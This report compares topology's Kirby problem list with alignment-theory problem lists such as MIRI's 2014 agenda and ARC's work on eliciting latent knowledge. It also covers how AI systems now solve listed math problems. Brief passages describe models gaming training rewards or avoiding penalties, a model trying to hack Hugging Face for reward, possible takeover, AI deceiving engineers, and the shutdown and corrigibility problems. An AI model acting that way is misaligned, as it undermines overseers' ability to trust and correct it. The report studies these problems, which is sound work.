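# Why alignment theory has no inherited list of open problems

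## What an inherited problem list is, and what alignment theory studies

A problem list is a collection of unsolved questions that researchers publish for others to work on. Some branches of mathematics have kept such lists for decades, and doctoral students still take thesis problems from them. AI alignment theorists, who study how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have written several lists since 2014. Whether anyone inherited those lists is less clear and depends partly on what counts as inheriting.

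A doctoral student needs a problem that is still open, that other people consider worth solving, and that one person can finish in a few years. Even experienced mathematicians find such problems hard to identify. When Misfeldt and Johansen interviewed thirteen tenured pure mathematicians for *Research mathematicians’ practices in selecting mathematical problems* (2015), none treated the choice as trivial, and one called it the hardest part of the work. Another described searching for a narrow range of questions between those too difficult for anyone and those too dull to bother with. A third said he could tell whether he had a chance with a problem much faster than he could twenty years earlier, an advantage that a beginning student lacks.

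A student can rely on a supervisor for that judgment. In his *Notes for prospective PhD advisees*, the mathematician Kiran Kedlaya offers a page of questions that interest him. He also sends students to talk with other mathematicians, several of whom have suggested the problem a student ended up working on. In Columbia University's *How does it work?*, a supervisor in algebra and number theory recalls suggesting three problems and letting students drift toward one. The supervisor adds that the initial problem may not matter very much.

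A shared list can offer a student a wider choice of problems than a single supervisor can. Rob Kirby, the topologist behind the best-known list in his field, credits an earlier list with giving him more projects to choose from than the people around him in graduate school could have, according to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024). A list also shows students which problems other researchers care about. Arunima Ray's adviser gave her Kirby's list soon after her qualifying exams so that she could see which big problems interested people. Solving a listed problem also earns credit that people outside the subfield can recognize. John Baldwin, one of the editors of the newest version, told the magazine that if a young mathematician has solved a Kirby problem, the recommendation letter mentions it. However, a student who picks a problem from a list may not solve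 it, since most of the problems on Kirby's earlier lists remain unsolved.

In this report, an inherited problem list is a list of open problems that people other than its authors keep using, citing and updating after the authors have moved on. Writing a list is quick. *The Importance of a Problem List* (2026), from the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), describes how participants at AIM workshops produce between eight and forty-eight open problems in about three hours on a Monday afternoon. Later use makes a list inherited, and the extent of that use varies. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, counts how many agendas address each of a set of core problems, which its compilers based on a list that a researcher known as davidad posted in 2023. This is inheritance to a degree, but the compilers also call the problems "noncanonical" and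 tie them to one particular view of the field.

### Alignment, alignment theory and agent foundations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains alignment in terms of what an AI system is "trying" to do. An aligned system would be helpful and honest with the people it works for, while a very capable system could still try to deceive them. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) describes how ordinary training might produce a misaligned system. Training rewards a model for succeeding at its task or appearing to succeed, so the model may take actions nobody intended. When developers penalize the bad behavior they notice, the model may learn to behave well or it may learn to avoid the penalty. The two look alike as long as developers can catch the bad behavior.

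Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual research on how to make advanced AI systems pursue intended goals. It is done mainly without experiments on existing models, which make up much of the research on this problem. Theorists give different reasons for working this way. ARC rejects a training method as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, which lets them discard most ideas without running experiments. ARC concedes that this approach may miss strategies that rely on some helpful structure in realistic models.

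Alex Altair, an independent researcher, gives a more radical reason. In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, he argues that the systems he wants to understand do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, while existing models do not show the phenomenon. In a long reply below the essay, a critic objected that humans are agents of a kind, as current models are to some extent, and that a theory of agency that applies to neither gives little reason for trust. The critic's argument seems stronger, especially since 2026, when Christiano wrote about a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward and argued that a model attempting a takeover would need only more of the same. This weakens the claim that theorists have nothing to test their ideas on, though it does not refute the case for theory.

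Agent foundations is the part of alignment theory that seeks formal accounts of agents, their reasoning, decisions and goals. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair loosely describes an agent as something that has a model of the world and a boundary with inputs and outputs, and that acts roughly as if to maximize a score over outcomes. He then asks what exactly that means. Another typical question concerns logical uncertainty, as when a person knows every line of a computer program but not what it will output, although the output follows from the lines by logic alone. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all such consequences, and MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists the lack of a satisfactory theory for reasoners who don't among its open problems. A contributor to the discussion that followed Altair's essay wrote in *Agent foundations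 paradigmatizing in math and science* that even what the field is "isn't well settled."

Alignment theory also includes work that needs no general account of agents. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations. Most of ARC's current work doesn't need such an account either. Its projects for newcomers in the MATS research training program, listed in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, include algorithms for estimating the expected output of simple neural networks.

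Two organizations wrote most of the material that follows. The first, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, originally to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It concentrated on foundational mathematics for alignment between 2013 and 2018. Since 2023 it has shifted much of its effort to public communication, and later to governance, because its leaders no longer expect anyone to solve alignment in time.

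ARC is a smaller nonprofit, also in Berkeley. Christiano founded it in 2021 and returned as executive director in 2026. A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical, even among AI safety organizations. ARC is unrelated to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests.

### Truth-valued and definition-seeking problems

A truth-valued problem is a statement in defined terms that is either true or false. For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Each term in the conjecture has a definition, so it is true or false whether or not anyone knows which. A single counterexample would refute it. A valid proof would establish it, and even a mathematician who found the question tedious would have to accept the proof.

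The question "What is a good explanation?" is a definition-seeking problem. It asks for the right formal definition of an informal idea, so judging an answer requires judging the definition. The question matters to ARC, whose plan rests on a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Nobody can prove or refute that claim until somebody defines "good explanation," and a careless definition would make it trivially true. For example, if a complete record of every arithmetic step inside a neural network counted as an explanation, every network would have one, but nobody would understand any network better.

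Rudolf Carnap gave the standard philosophical account of this kind of work in 1950. He called it explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one. Carnap held that because the original concept is inexact, no replacement can be correct or incorrect in the sense of matching it exactly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he asked instead that the new concept be similar to the old one, exact, simple, and fruitful (useful in stating many general laws or theorems). For example, no observation could have shown the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, to be false, but the definition kept most of the old usage and was much clearer. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Anyone who proposes a formal definition of "agent" can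 expect a similar objection.

The two kinds of problem overlap. W. V. Quine suggested asking what job a concept has to do and accepting any definition that does it. In mathematics, a definition of ordered pairs has to meet just one requirement, that (x, y) equals (z, w) only if x equals z and y equals w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets it, as anybody can check. Once people agree on the requirements, the problem of finding a definition that meets them, or proving that there is none, is about as well posed as a conjecture, so the difficulty shifts to agreeing on the requirements.

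How often that step succeeds is disputed. Altair's model is the theory of computation, where researchers agree almost unanimously that the mathematical notion of computability captures the informal idea of a procedure one can carry out. His critic replied that computation may be a nearly unique case, and that many other ideas that make intuitive sense have never been neatly formalized. One success doesn't show that "agent" or "optimization" will be formalized too. Altair keeps a set of examples for checking a definition of optimization, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in its bottle, and biological evolution. But he wants the definition to clarify the status of these examples, so he can't fix the right answers in advance.

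People sometimes disagree about whether there is a question at all. In the discussion *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment?*, one contributor's open problem was to find the right mathematical language for modularity and boundaries. Another called this "ill-posed," since one could discuss boundaries in several mathematical frameworks. People would be unlikely to have this disagreement about Goldbach's conjecture.

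### Four tests for a stable problem

A problem can have a true or false answer and still not be worth a thesis. There are endless conjectures that nobody cares about, and mathematicians decide which problems matter through a social process, even if the truth of each one is objective. This report applies four tests to every case, which together cover more of what a student would want to know. The tests were made for this comparison and have not been proposed by mathematicians or alignment researchers.

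- The wording lasts. Someone who comes back after several years finds the same question, or a revision that says openly what changed.
- Outsiders work on it. People who neither wrote the problem nor work for its authors spend research time on it.
- People agree on what would solve it, so that a stranger to the authors could recognize a solution without asking them.
- Solving it earns credit from people who decide on degrees, jobs and publication.

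The results can differ from test to test. Many questions on Kirby's earlier lists went out of fashion before anyone solved them. Their wording and solution conditions are as good as ever, but solving them now earns less credit. One mathematician interviewed by Misfeldt and Johansen said that a problem often develops while he works on it, and that the methods he invents along the way frequently matter more than the solution. A group might therefore abandon the wording of its problems because it had learned something, so failing the first test is not in itself a sign of bad research, although the change is awkward for a student in the third year of a thesis on the old version.

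### Agendas, posed problems, prizes and lists

The documents that people loosely call problem lists commit their authors to different things. A research agenda sets out what its authors plan to work on and why. Altair hesitated to publish his because he thought an agenda sounded like a promise to pursue specific problems for a long time, whereas he drops a line of work as soon as he stops thinking it valuable. That is sensible for a researcher who has no adviser and compares his stage to the start of a PhD, but it makes an agenda risky for anyone else to build on.

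Posing a single problem is less of a commitment. Researchers state one question, argue that it matters, and invite others to try it. ARC did this in its first technical report, which presented eliciting latent knowledge as an open problem central to alignment. A prize question adds money, a judge, and usually a deadline. The judge has to decide what counts as progress, and that decision can substitute for general agreement during the contest but may not hold afterward. A maintained list has editors who collect problems from many people, record what has happened to them, and revise the list as the field changes. Only a maintained list has upkeep built in, though readers can keep the other forms going if enough of them want to.

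Topology students inherit the Kirby list, a maintained list of problems first published in 1978. In alignment theory, MIRI's technical agenda of 2014 set out fifteen problems, but MIRI later regrouped its problems and then abandoned the list. ARC ran a prize contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including where human overseers cannot check. ARC later posed more formal problems about explaining neural networks. Individual researchers and funders have compiled further lists in agent foundations. Academics took up the shutdown problem, which asks for an agent that switches off when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing. They also took up program equilibrium, which concerns games between programs that can read one another's strategies before choosing whether to cooperate.

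## The Kirby list in topology: a problem list that students do inherit

Low-dimensional topology is the study of shapes of up to four dimensions, including knots. Bending or stretching a shape does not count as changing it, but tearing it does. Topologists have kept one problem list going since 1978. Its three editions are known as K1, K2 and K3 after Rob Kirby, who compiled the first two and helped edit the third.

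### From Milnor's seven problems to K3

Kirby himself started from someone else's list. In 1963, as a graduate student in Chicago, he attended a conference in Seattle where John Milnor presented the seven open problems in topology that Milnor considered most important. The last was the annulus conjecture. If one circle lies inside another in the plane, the region between them is always a ring (an annulus), however much the circles wobble. The conjecture is that in higher dimensions, the region between two nested, reasonably well-behaved spheres is always a thickened sphere. Kirby proved this for five dimensions and above in 1969. According to Quanta Magazine, the University of California, Los Angeles then promoted him directly from assistant to full professor and doubled his salary, and two years later he won the Veblen Prize.

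Kirby began his own list in August 1976, at an American Mathematical Society conference at Stanford. He collected problems for two years by phone, by letter and in conversation, and published about 80 of them in 1978. He sorted them into chapters on knots, surfaces, three-dimensional manifolds and four-dimensional manifolds, with a fifth chapter for everything else. (A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the earth does.) He consulted widely but says he was "pretty much the final arbiter" of what went in.

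This list was nearly out of date within a few years. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, the claim that certain objects that resemble spheres must be spheres. Over the next year William Thurston and Simon Donaldson brought new tools into topology from other parts of mathematics. Kirby had other work and did not decide to overhaul the list until 1993. By then he could collect problems by email, and the list had grown to 415 problems when he published the second edition in 1997.

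Ruberman, a former student of Kirby's who became an editor of K3, says on his website that K2 contains the original list, K1, together with updates and new problems. A student in 1997 could therefore look up a question from 1978 and find out what had happened to it. This seems to be much of why the list lasted, since readers could still see the old wording after the field moved on.

Daniel Ruberman and İnanç Baykur began collecting problems for a third edition (K3) around 2013. It took them ten years to bring a group of topologists together in person, at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) in Pasadena from October 30 to November 3, 2023. At most AIM workshops, a scribe writes up the problems from the opening session for a public archive, and groups of four to six people spend the other afternoons trying to solve some of them. Participants in the K3 workshop spent the whole week choosing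 and writing problems.

*K3*, Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman's summary of the workshop, explains how a problem got onto the list. The organizers had asked the roughly three dozen participants to review the old problems in their areas beforehand and to develop new ones. Small groups discussed each proposal, often reformulating the question, until they agreed on whether to include it and in what form. An expert, or sometimes a participant who wanted to learn the topic, then typed it up. Another participant had to review the text and "second" it before it went into a journal-style editorial system for further evaluation after the workshop. About 230 problems were complete by Friday.

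In 2024 the editors hoped to publish by the end of that year, but the publisher's page for the book, Baykur, Kirby and Ruberman's *K3* (2026), gave a date of June 10, 2026. The page listed close to 400 problems, containing nearly a thousand subproblems, questions and conjectures. Several hundred researchers had contributed. Quanta Magazine counted 14 editors in 2024, while a reference in *The Crossing Number and Arc Index of Satellite Knots* (2026) names 16 people. The book did come out, and by September 2026 other papers were citing it as a 430-page volume.

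The editors disagreed for a while about whether to keep K3 updated. An online version could stay current, but Baykur valued K1 and K2 as records of how topologists thought in the 1970s and 1990s and wanted K3 to be a similar record. They seem to have settled on doing both. The printed book stays fixed, which also gives an author who solves a problem something to cite, and the editors plan to post periodic updates on its web page. A separate effort is under way to bring K2 up to date.

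### What an entry contains

Each K3 problem comes with a statement, background and references. Problem 1.28(a), the wrapping number conjecture, which Jim Hoste and Józef Przytycki proposed in 1995, shows how much a short statement can depend on shared definitions.

The conjecture concerns a closed loop of string inside a solid doughnut. The loop's wrapping number is the fewest times the string can pass through a slice across the doughnut, including slices that bend. This number is hard to find directly because one has to show that no possible slice gives a smaller count.

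Hoste and Przytycki wanted to read the number from a polynomial called the Kauffman bracket, which can be computed from a drawing of the string. The computation replaces each crossing in turn, turning one drawing into two that lack that crossing, one with weight A and the other with weight A⁻¹. Once all the crossings are gone, only circles remain. A circle that could shrink to a point contributes a factor of −A² − A⁻², and a circle that runs around the hole of the doughnut contributes a factor of z. Adding up the terms from all the drawings gives a polynomial in z, and the highest power of z left after terms cancel is called the annular degree.

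Half of the conjecture is easy to prove. If the drawing crosses a line from the hole to the outer edge r times, removing crossings leaves at most r circles around the hole. The annular degree is therefore at most the wrapping number. The conjecture is that the two are always equal, so it could fail only if all the terms with the highest expected power of z canceled.

*A counterexample to the wrapping number conjecture* (Ren, 2026) presents a knot for which they do cancel. Its wrapping number is 4, but its bracket contains no power of z above 2. Ren first considers a related figure made of three loops, where the coefficient of z⁴ is (−A² − A⁻²) + (A² + A⁻²) = 0. Ren then shows in two independent ways that every slice meets the knot at least four times. One uses annular Khovanov homology, a more sensitive relative of the bracket, and the other uses a computer calculation in hyperbolic geometry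 with rigorous error bounds. OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra found the knot autonomously and essentially supplied the proofs, except the one that uses hyperbolic geometry.

A topologist who has never met Hoste, Przytycki or the editors can check this answer. Most alignment problems in the following sections lack this advantage of a true-or-false problem. But a useful update to the entry would need to say more than "false". Ren's knot does not refute a weaker conjecture that uses annular Khovanov homology in place of the bracket, because the homology gives the correct answer of 4. Ren also asks whether a family of refined brackets always detects the wrapping number. For this knot, the bracket of a doubled version has annular degree 8, which shows that the wrapping number is 4. A student could work on both questions now, but would not find them in the original statement.

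### What students use the list for

In 2011, Arunima Ray's adviser gave her K2, an edition of the Kirby list, to show her what interested the field rather than to give her a thesis problem. Milnor's list similarly widened Kirby's own choice of projects, but he proved the annulus conjecture six years after hearing of it, when he was an assistant professor. He thinks a list is most valuable for students who don't necessarily want to do what their adviser tells them. In both cases the list helped a young mathematician see beyond one department, but neither is an example of a student solving a listed problem for a doctorate.

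Tye Lidman, one of the topologists named on K3, gives younger students similar advice. In his blog post *Open Problems*, he recommends getting to know a few Kirby problems, spending a little time on them, and returning to them after learning more. Some of the problems are very hard, but he thinks many only need somebody to apply the right idea, and students can learn a lot from earlier attempts even if they don't have that idea. He also says that solving a Kirby problem "adds to your brand", which matters for jobs and invitations to speak. Baldwin's remark about recommendation letters supports this.

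A doctoral student probably has a poor chance of solving a listed problem. The K3 editors wanted hard problems, and Maggie Miller, one of the editors, said that a solution should have the potential to change the field. Baykur guessed that maybe a small percentage could be solved in the next two to three years, which is about as long as many doctoral students have for their main project. Students can instead try a subproblem or a special case, and Lidman says that researchers who can't solve a Kirby problem commonly do something similar. He also recommends John Baldwin's website of open problems in Floer homology, a set of tools for telling three-dimensional manifolds apart, because some of its problems are more manageable.

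There appears to be no published count of how many theses start from lists, and a count would be hard to interpret, because a supervisor who suggests a problem may have found it on a list years before. The evidence is mostly recollections like those above, which suggest that supervisors match most students to their problems, and that both can learn from a list what the rest of the field would care about.

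Robert Lipshitz, another of the topologists named on K3, helped construct an algebraic group that can be used to tell knots apart. He wanted to know whether this group contains torsion, meaning a nonzero element that gives zero when added to itself enough times. This is a clear example of a truth-valued problem. In *On Khovanov local equivalence groups*, Lipshitz (2026) recalls suggesting it to at least three graduate students over a few years, none of whom was interested. He thinks they were right. Although he and a few others would have liked to know the answer, it might have had no consequences for actual knots, and the techniques seemed too elementary to excite much of the community.

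Three students in one subfield are weak evidence about mathematics in general, but their story is some evidence that a precise question is not enough to attract a doctoral student. By Lipshitz's account, the problem met every test in this report except the one about credit, and failing that test was a good enough reason to leave it alone.

### Reasons not to idealize a list

Most problems on K1 and K2 remained unsolved, but the editors did not copy them all into the new edition. Participants spent part of the last two days in Pasadena reviewing K2 to choose a small percentage of its open problems to include. The others are still as well defined as they were in 1997, but the editors of the field's main list no longer recommend them. A student who had started on one of them may have found that fewer people were interested by the time the proof was finished.

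Who takes part can affect which problems topologists recommend. Miller described some subfields as prestigious and others as ones that "nobody cares about". Kirby has argued that discrimination does not explain the small number of women in mathematics, a view many mathematicians reject. Lidman, who disagrees with Kirby on this, heard that perhaps many people stayed away from the 2023 workshop because Kirby was involved. He wondered whether their absence would affect which subfields K3 covers. Ray, who attended, did not think Kirby's views affected how the conference felt. It would be difficult to find out whether any problems are missing because people stayed away.

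Lidman worries more generally that the list has made the field too focused on solving problems, or perhaps that this focus produced the list. He suspects that low-dimensional topologists value building general theories less than researchers in the neighboring field of symplectic geometry do. He also asks why fifty people should work in parallel on some of the same problems when they could organize a joint attempt. Many topologists have worked on unknotting numbers, but almost none study knots made of rope with some thickness. There are open questions about those knots too, and they may matter more outside mathematics.

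These criticisms seem fair, but their weight is hard to judge because nobody can observe how topology would have developed without the list. Crowding also has advantages for a student. If fifty people work on related questions, one of them may finish first, but they can also read the student's thesis, referee papers and sit on hiring committees. A student working alone on a better question may not have that support.

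David Hilbert's 23 problems, published in 1900, form the most famous list in mathematics. Some were as definite as anything in K3, but others were less so. The third asked whether two solids of equal volume, such as a cube and a pyramid, can always be cut into matching pieces, and Max Dehn showed almost at once that they cannot. The sixth called for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and the twenty-third asked mathematicians to develop the calculus of variations further, a task with no end point. Historians often describe the fourth, about geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, as too vaguely stated for anyone to say whether it has been solved.

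Mathematicians could disagree about whether even a precise question on Hilbert's list had been solved. His first problem included the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that it can be neither disproved nor proved from the standard axioms of set theory. Some mathematicians regard this as the solution, while others are looking for new axioms that would settle the question.

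The tenth problem, by contrast, was partly definition-seeking when Hilbert posed it and became truth-valued later. Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Nobody could have proved that there is no such procedure until the 1930s, when Alan Turing and others defined what a procedure is. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. Mathematicians kept working on the problem while it was still partly vague, which makes it hard to argue that vague problems alone stop people from inheriting a list. However, Hilbert was already one of the leading mathematicians of his time, and his list also included precise problems that people were solving.

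### What AI systems now do to problem lists

AI systems began solving K3 problems before the book's announced publication date. *Undecidability problems for semifree DG algebras* (Manolescu and Rozenblyum, May 2026) answered half of Problem 5.16, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine if two algebraic objects of a type that topologists use to study knots and related shapes are equivalent. No such algorithm exists for the noncommutative type, where the order of multiplication matters, but the commutative half remains open. Aletheia, a mathematical research agent from Google DeepMind, produced two solutions essentially autonomously. Manolescu and Rozenblyum checked them, noticed that they covered more cases than the agent had been asked about, and improved the exposition. They call the solutions "rather simple" in retrospect and think an expert in decidability might have found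 them with some thought, although topologists had not.

Mathematicians have also used AI to solve problems from other lists. *Lipshitz-Sarkar refines mirrors more than Khovanov* (He, 2026) uses a ChatGPT model to answer one of eleven questions about knots that Lipshitz and a coauthor posed in 2018. *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) solves several problems from a long-running list in group theory. Its authors found all the solutions with AI assistance and then checked them independently. The Jacobian conjecture was on a list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century that Stephen Smale wrote in 1998. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a mathematician used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a three-dimensional counterexample.

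People still contributed to some of these results. The topologist Marc Lackenby, who is also named on K3, gave a Kourovka problem to the Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). One part of the system wrote a proof and another found a flaw in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever, and realized he knew how to fill the gap.

Published successes exaggerate how easily AI systems solve listed problems, because failures mostly go unreported. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, it put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Trials on a whole list are more informative. The largest use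 the problems of Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions that Thomas Bloom now collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports that Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia on 700 of these problems and obtained 212 candidate solutions. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully addressed the intended problem.

The gap between 63 and 13 suggests that stating a problem formally doesn't settle what would solve it. Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and according to another article in Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A literal reading can leave a loophole that makes the problem trivial. Human readers usually recognize the intended question, so a list can circulate for decades before anyone notices the loophole.

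In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, tested more recent models on 68 open Erdős problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them in the run with a fixed budget. Epoch AI also keeps a set of open problems contributed by mathematicians. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first of these a model solved was a 2019 conjecture that the two mathematicians who posed it had tried several times to prove. One of them, Will Brian, had rated it only moderately interesting, though he expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. Such a result could have made a respectable thesis chapter.

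Lipshitz eventually gave his torsion problem to Anthropic's Claude models because he thought it was not worth a graduate student's time and needed only elementary arguments that a person could check line by line. The models did most of the research over at least several hundred exchanges and found the torsion. Lipshitz spent between 50 and 100 hours rewriting and checking the proofs. His paper ends with its own list of six problems, in what he guesses is increasing order of difficulty. He thinks current models might be able to solve the first four with a little more effort or luck, and that only the last is likely to be worth much human time.

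## MIRI's 2014 technical agenda and its fifteen problems

In December 2014, MIRI published fifteen open problems in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. They later revised the document for an anthology as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which still carries the 2014 report number. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the new title was meant to help readers distinguish the agenda from a second one about machine learning. The revision changed the discussion around the problems but not their wording.

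The agenda comes with six supporting papers, one for each of its research topics, and an annotated bibliography that runs to January 2015. MIRI wanted outsiders to use the list and wrote on its web page of the same title that it hoped the open problems would guide "researchers eager to do early work on AI alignment." For eleven of the fifteen problems, however, the suggested further reading is a paper that MIRI's own Soares or Fallenstein wrote or co-wrote. One exception is the only problem labeled philosophical, about what to do when one is morally uncertain, for which the reference is William MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis on that question.

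### How Soares and Fallenstein chose the problems

Nobody in 2014 knew what an AI system smarter than people would look like, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted questions that would matter for almost any design. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by listing every possible move and reply to the end of the game and working backward. No computer can search every line of play, but a programmer who understands this ideal method knows what a practical shortcut should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar ideals for reasoning and decision-making in general.

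The analogy explains why so many of Soares and Fallenstein's problems involve finding a definition, but it has a weakness. The rules of chess define checkmate, so Shannon already knew what winning was, and anyone could confirm that his procedure would find a win if there was one. Soares and Fallenstein had to look for the equivalent of checkmate as well as the procedure.

MIRI used four criteria to choose the problems. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for someone to make progress immediately. It had to be uncrowded, so MIRI left out program verification (proving that software does what it should), which it considered crucial to reliable systems but which many people were already studying. It had to be focused, meaning more useful for aligning AI systems than for making them capable. Finally, it had to be unsafe to delegate to AI systems. A capable system with poor vision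 could still help engineers improve computer vision, but they could hardly trust a system with incentives to deceive them to remove those incentives.

The fourth criterion rests on an argument that applies beyond safety. Soares and Fallenstein thought it risky to hand over a task before understanding what the task is. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but before the theory existed they could only have asked for good ways to change their mind. GPT-6 Astra refuted the wrapping number conjecture because Hoste and Przytycki had said exactly what would refute it. If the argument is right, people will have to keep working on definition-seeking problems for longer than on conjectures. That might make such problems more attractive to a student now than they were in 2014, although an AI system could also propose definitions for people to judge.

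These criteria are sensible for an institute that wants to know where its work will make the most difference. They are less suitable for a doctoral student, who would lack the support that topologists get from working in a crowded field. None of the four requires agreement on what would solve a problem. In the revised version of the agenda, MIRI wrote that the problems seemed amenable to progress, but that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved." MIRI also reported that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI research, and conceded that progress on them might make capable systems easier to build.

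### The fifteen problems

The table follows the agenda's order. The last column classifies each problem as truth-valued or definition-seeking. This classification is a judgment based on how each problem is worded, since Soares and Fallenstein did not sort their problems this way.

| Topic | Problem | The question in plain words | Definition-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | What does it mean to predict the world well from inside it? | Yes |
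| Realistic world-models | Ontology identification | How can a system find the things its goals refer to, such as diamonds, in its own model of the world? | Yes |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always picks the best action open to a given agent in a given world? | Yes |
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a program chose something other than what it does choose? | Yes |
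| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited time approximate consistent probabilities for logical claims? | Partly: the ideal has a definition, but a good approximation does not |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for logical claims are satisfactory and possible to approximate? | Yes |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter agent without working out everything it will do? | Yes |
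| Vingean reflection | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust another agent that reasons as it does, without paradox? | Partly: the paradoxes are precise, but "very high confidence" is not |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent may be dangerously flawed? | Yes |
| Error tolerance | Utility indifference | Can an agent's goals switch on demand without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch? | Partly: a yes-or-no question once "incentive" has a definition |
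| Error tolerance | Domesticity | How can designers safely motivate an agent to have little impact? | Yes |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system turn raw observations into models with several levels of detail? | Partly: it asks for a method, but success depends on ontology identification |
| Value specification | Ambiguity identification | How can a system notice distinctions that its training examples never covered? | Partly: it asks for a method, but a "neglected" distinction has no definition |
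| Value specification | Operator modeling | How can a system model the person in charge and extract that person's preferences? | Yes |
| Value specification | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when one is unsure what one should do? | Yes |

All fifteen problems are questions, most beginning with "what," "how" or "can," and nobody could prove or refute any of them as worded. Two ask for something "satisfactory." Soares and Fallenstein also use the word in the surrounding discussion, where they call one technique for utility indifference a partial solution that is not fully satisfactory. Utility indifference is still the closest problem on the list to a conjecture, and it is closely related to the shutdown problem that academics later took up.

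Vernor Vinge emphasized how hard it is for people to predict the behavior of minds smarter than their own. An agent that could work out everything its successor would do would be at least as smart as the successor, so to trust a smarter successor it needs more general grounds. It might reason that the successor thinks as it does and that its own thinking is sound. But Gödel and later logicians showed that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own soundness unless it is inconsistent. The Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb, is the problem of finding grounds for trust that don't depend on such a proof.

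Theorists lack a definition of logical counterfactuals even for a simple case. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A copy that reasons only about causes should defect, since it cannot affect the other. But the copies always do the same thing, so it seems each should cooperate. To justify cooperating, a theorist has to say what would happen if the program did something it does not in fact do, and which other programs would change with it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program would count as a copy if it were written in another programming language, or if it acted the same way only 98 percent of the time. They were encouraged by Bárász and colleagues' programs, which cooperate by proving things about each other's code.

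The problems also depend on one another. MIRI's researchers thought that formalizing naturalized induction and developing a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals would both require a theory of logical uncertainty. A student who picked one problem might therefore have to wait for someone else to solve another, or guess what the solution would look like.

### Naturalized induction

Induction here means predicting what comes next from what has come before. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to do this. His predictor receives a string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and guesses each digit before it arrives. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the string.

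1. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a program of n bits gets 2⁻ⁿ.
2. After each new bit, the predictor discards every program whose output does not match the string so far.
3. The remaining programs vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only two programs are left. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 10 bits long and outputs only 1s from now on. (Real programs would be longer.) Their weights are 1/32 and 1/1024, so the shorter program has 32/33 of the total weight, and the predictor gives a probability of about 97 percent that the next bit is 0. No computer can run this procedure in full, but it is a useful standard because it predicts as well as any method a computer could run, apart from a fixed amount of error.

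Solomonoff settled which worlds are possible (any program), which are more likely initially (the shorter ones), and what makes a predictor good (guessing the next bit). These answers assume a predictor that sits outside the world and receives bits through a single channel, so nothing in the world can damage it or run a copy of it. A real AI system is a physical object inside the world it is trying to predict. Solomonoff's predictor can't represent this possibility, because its hypotheses are all computable and it is not, so none of them describes a world that contains it. Naturalized induction is the problem of finding what should replace Solomonoff's three answers for a predictor that is part of its world.

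A student who wanted to prove a theorem about this would first have to define which worlds contain a given agent. It seems natural to say that a world contains a program if something in it runs that program, but the student would still have to decide whether copies in other languages count, and whether copies that are right 98 percent of the time do. Under a loose enough definition, the random motion of molecules in a rock would count as running the program, while under a very strict one, even the computer on the student's desk might not.

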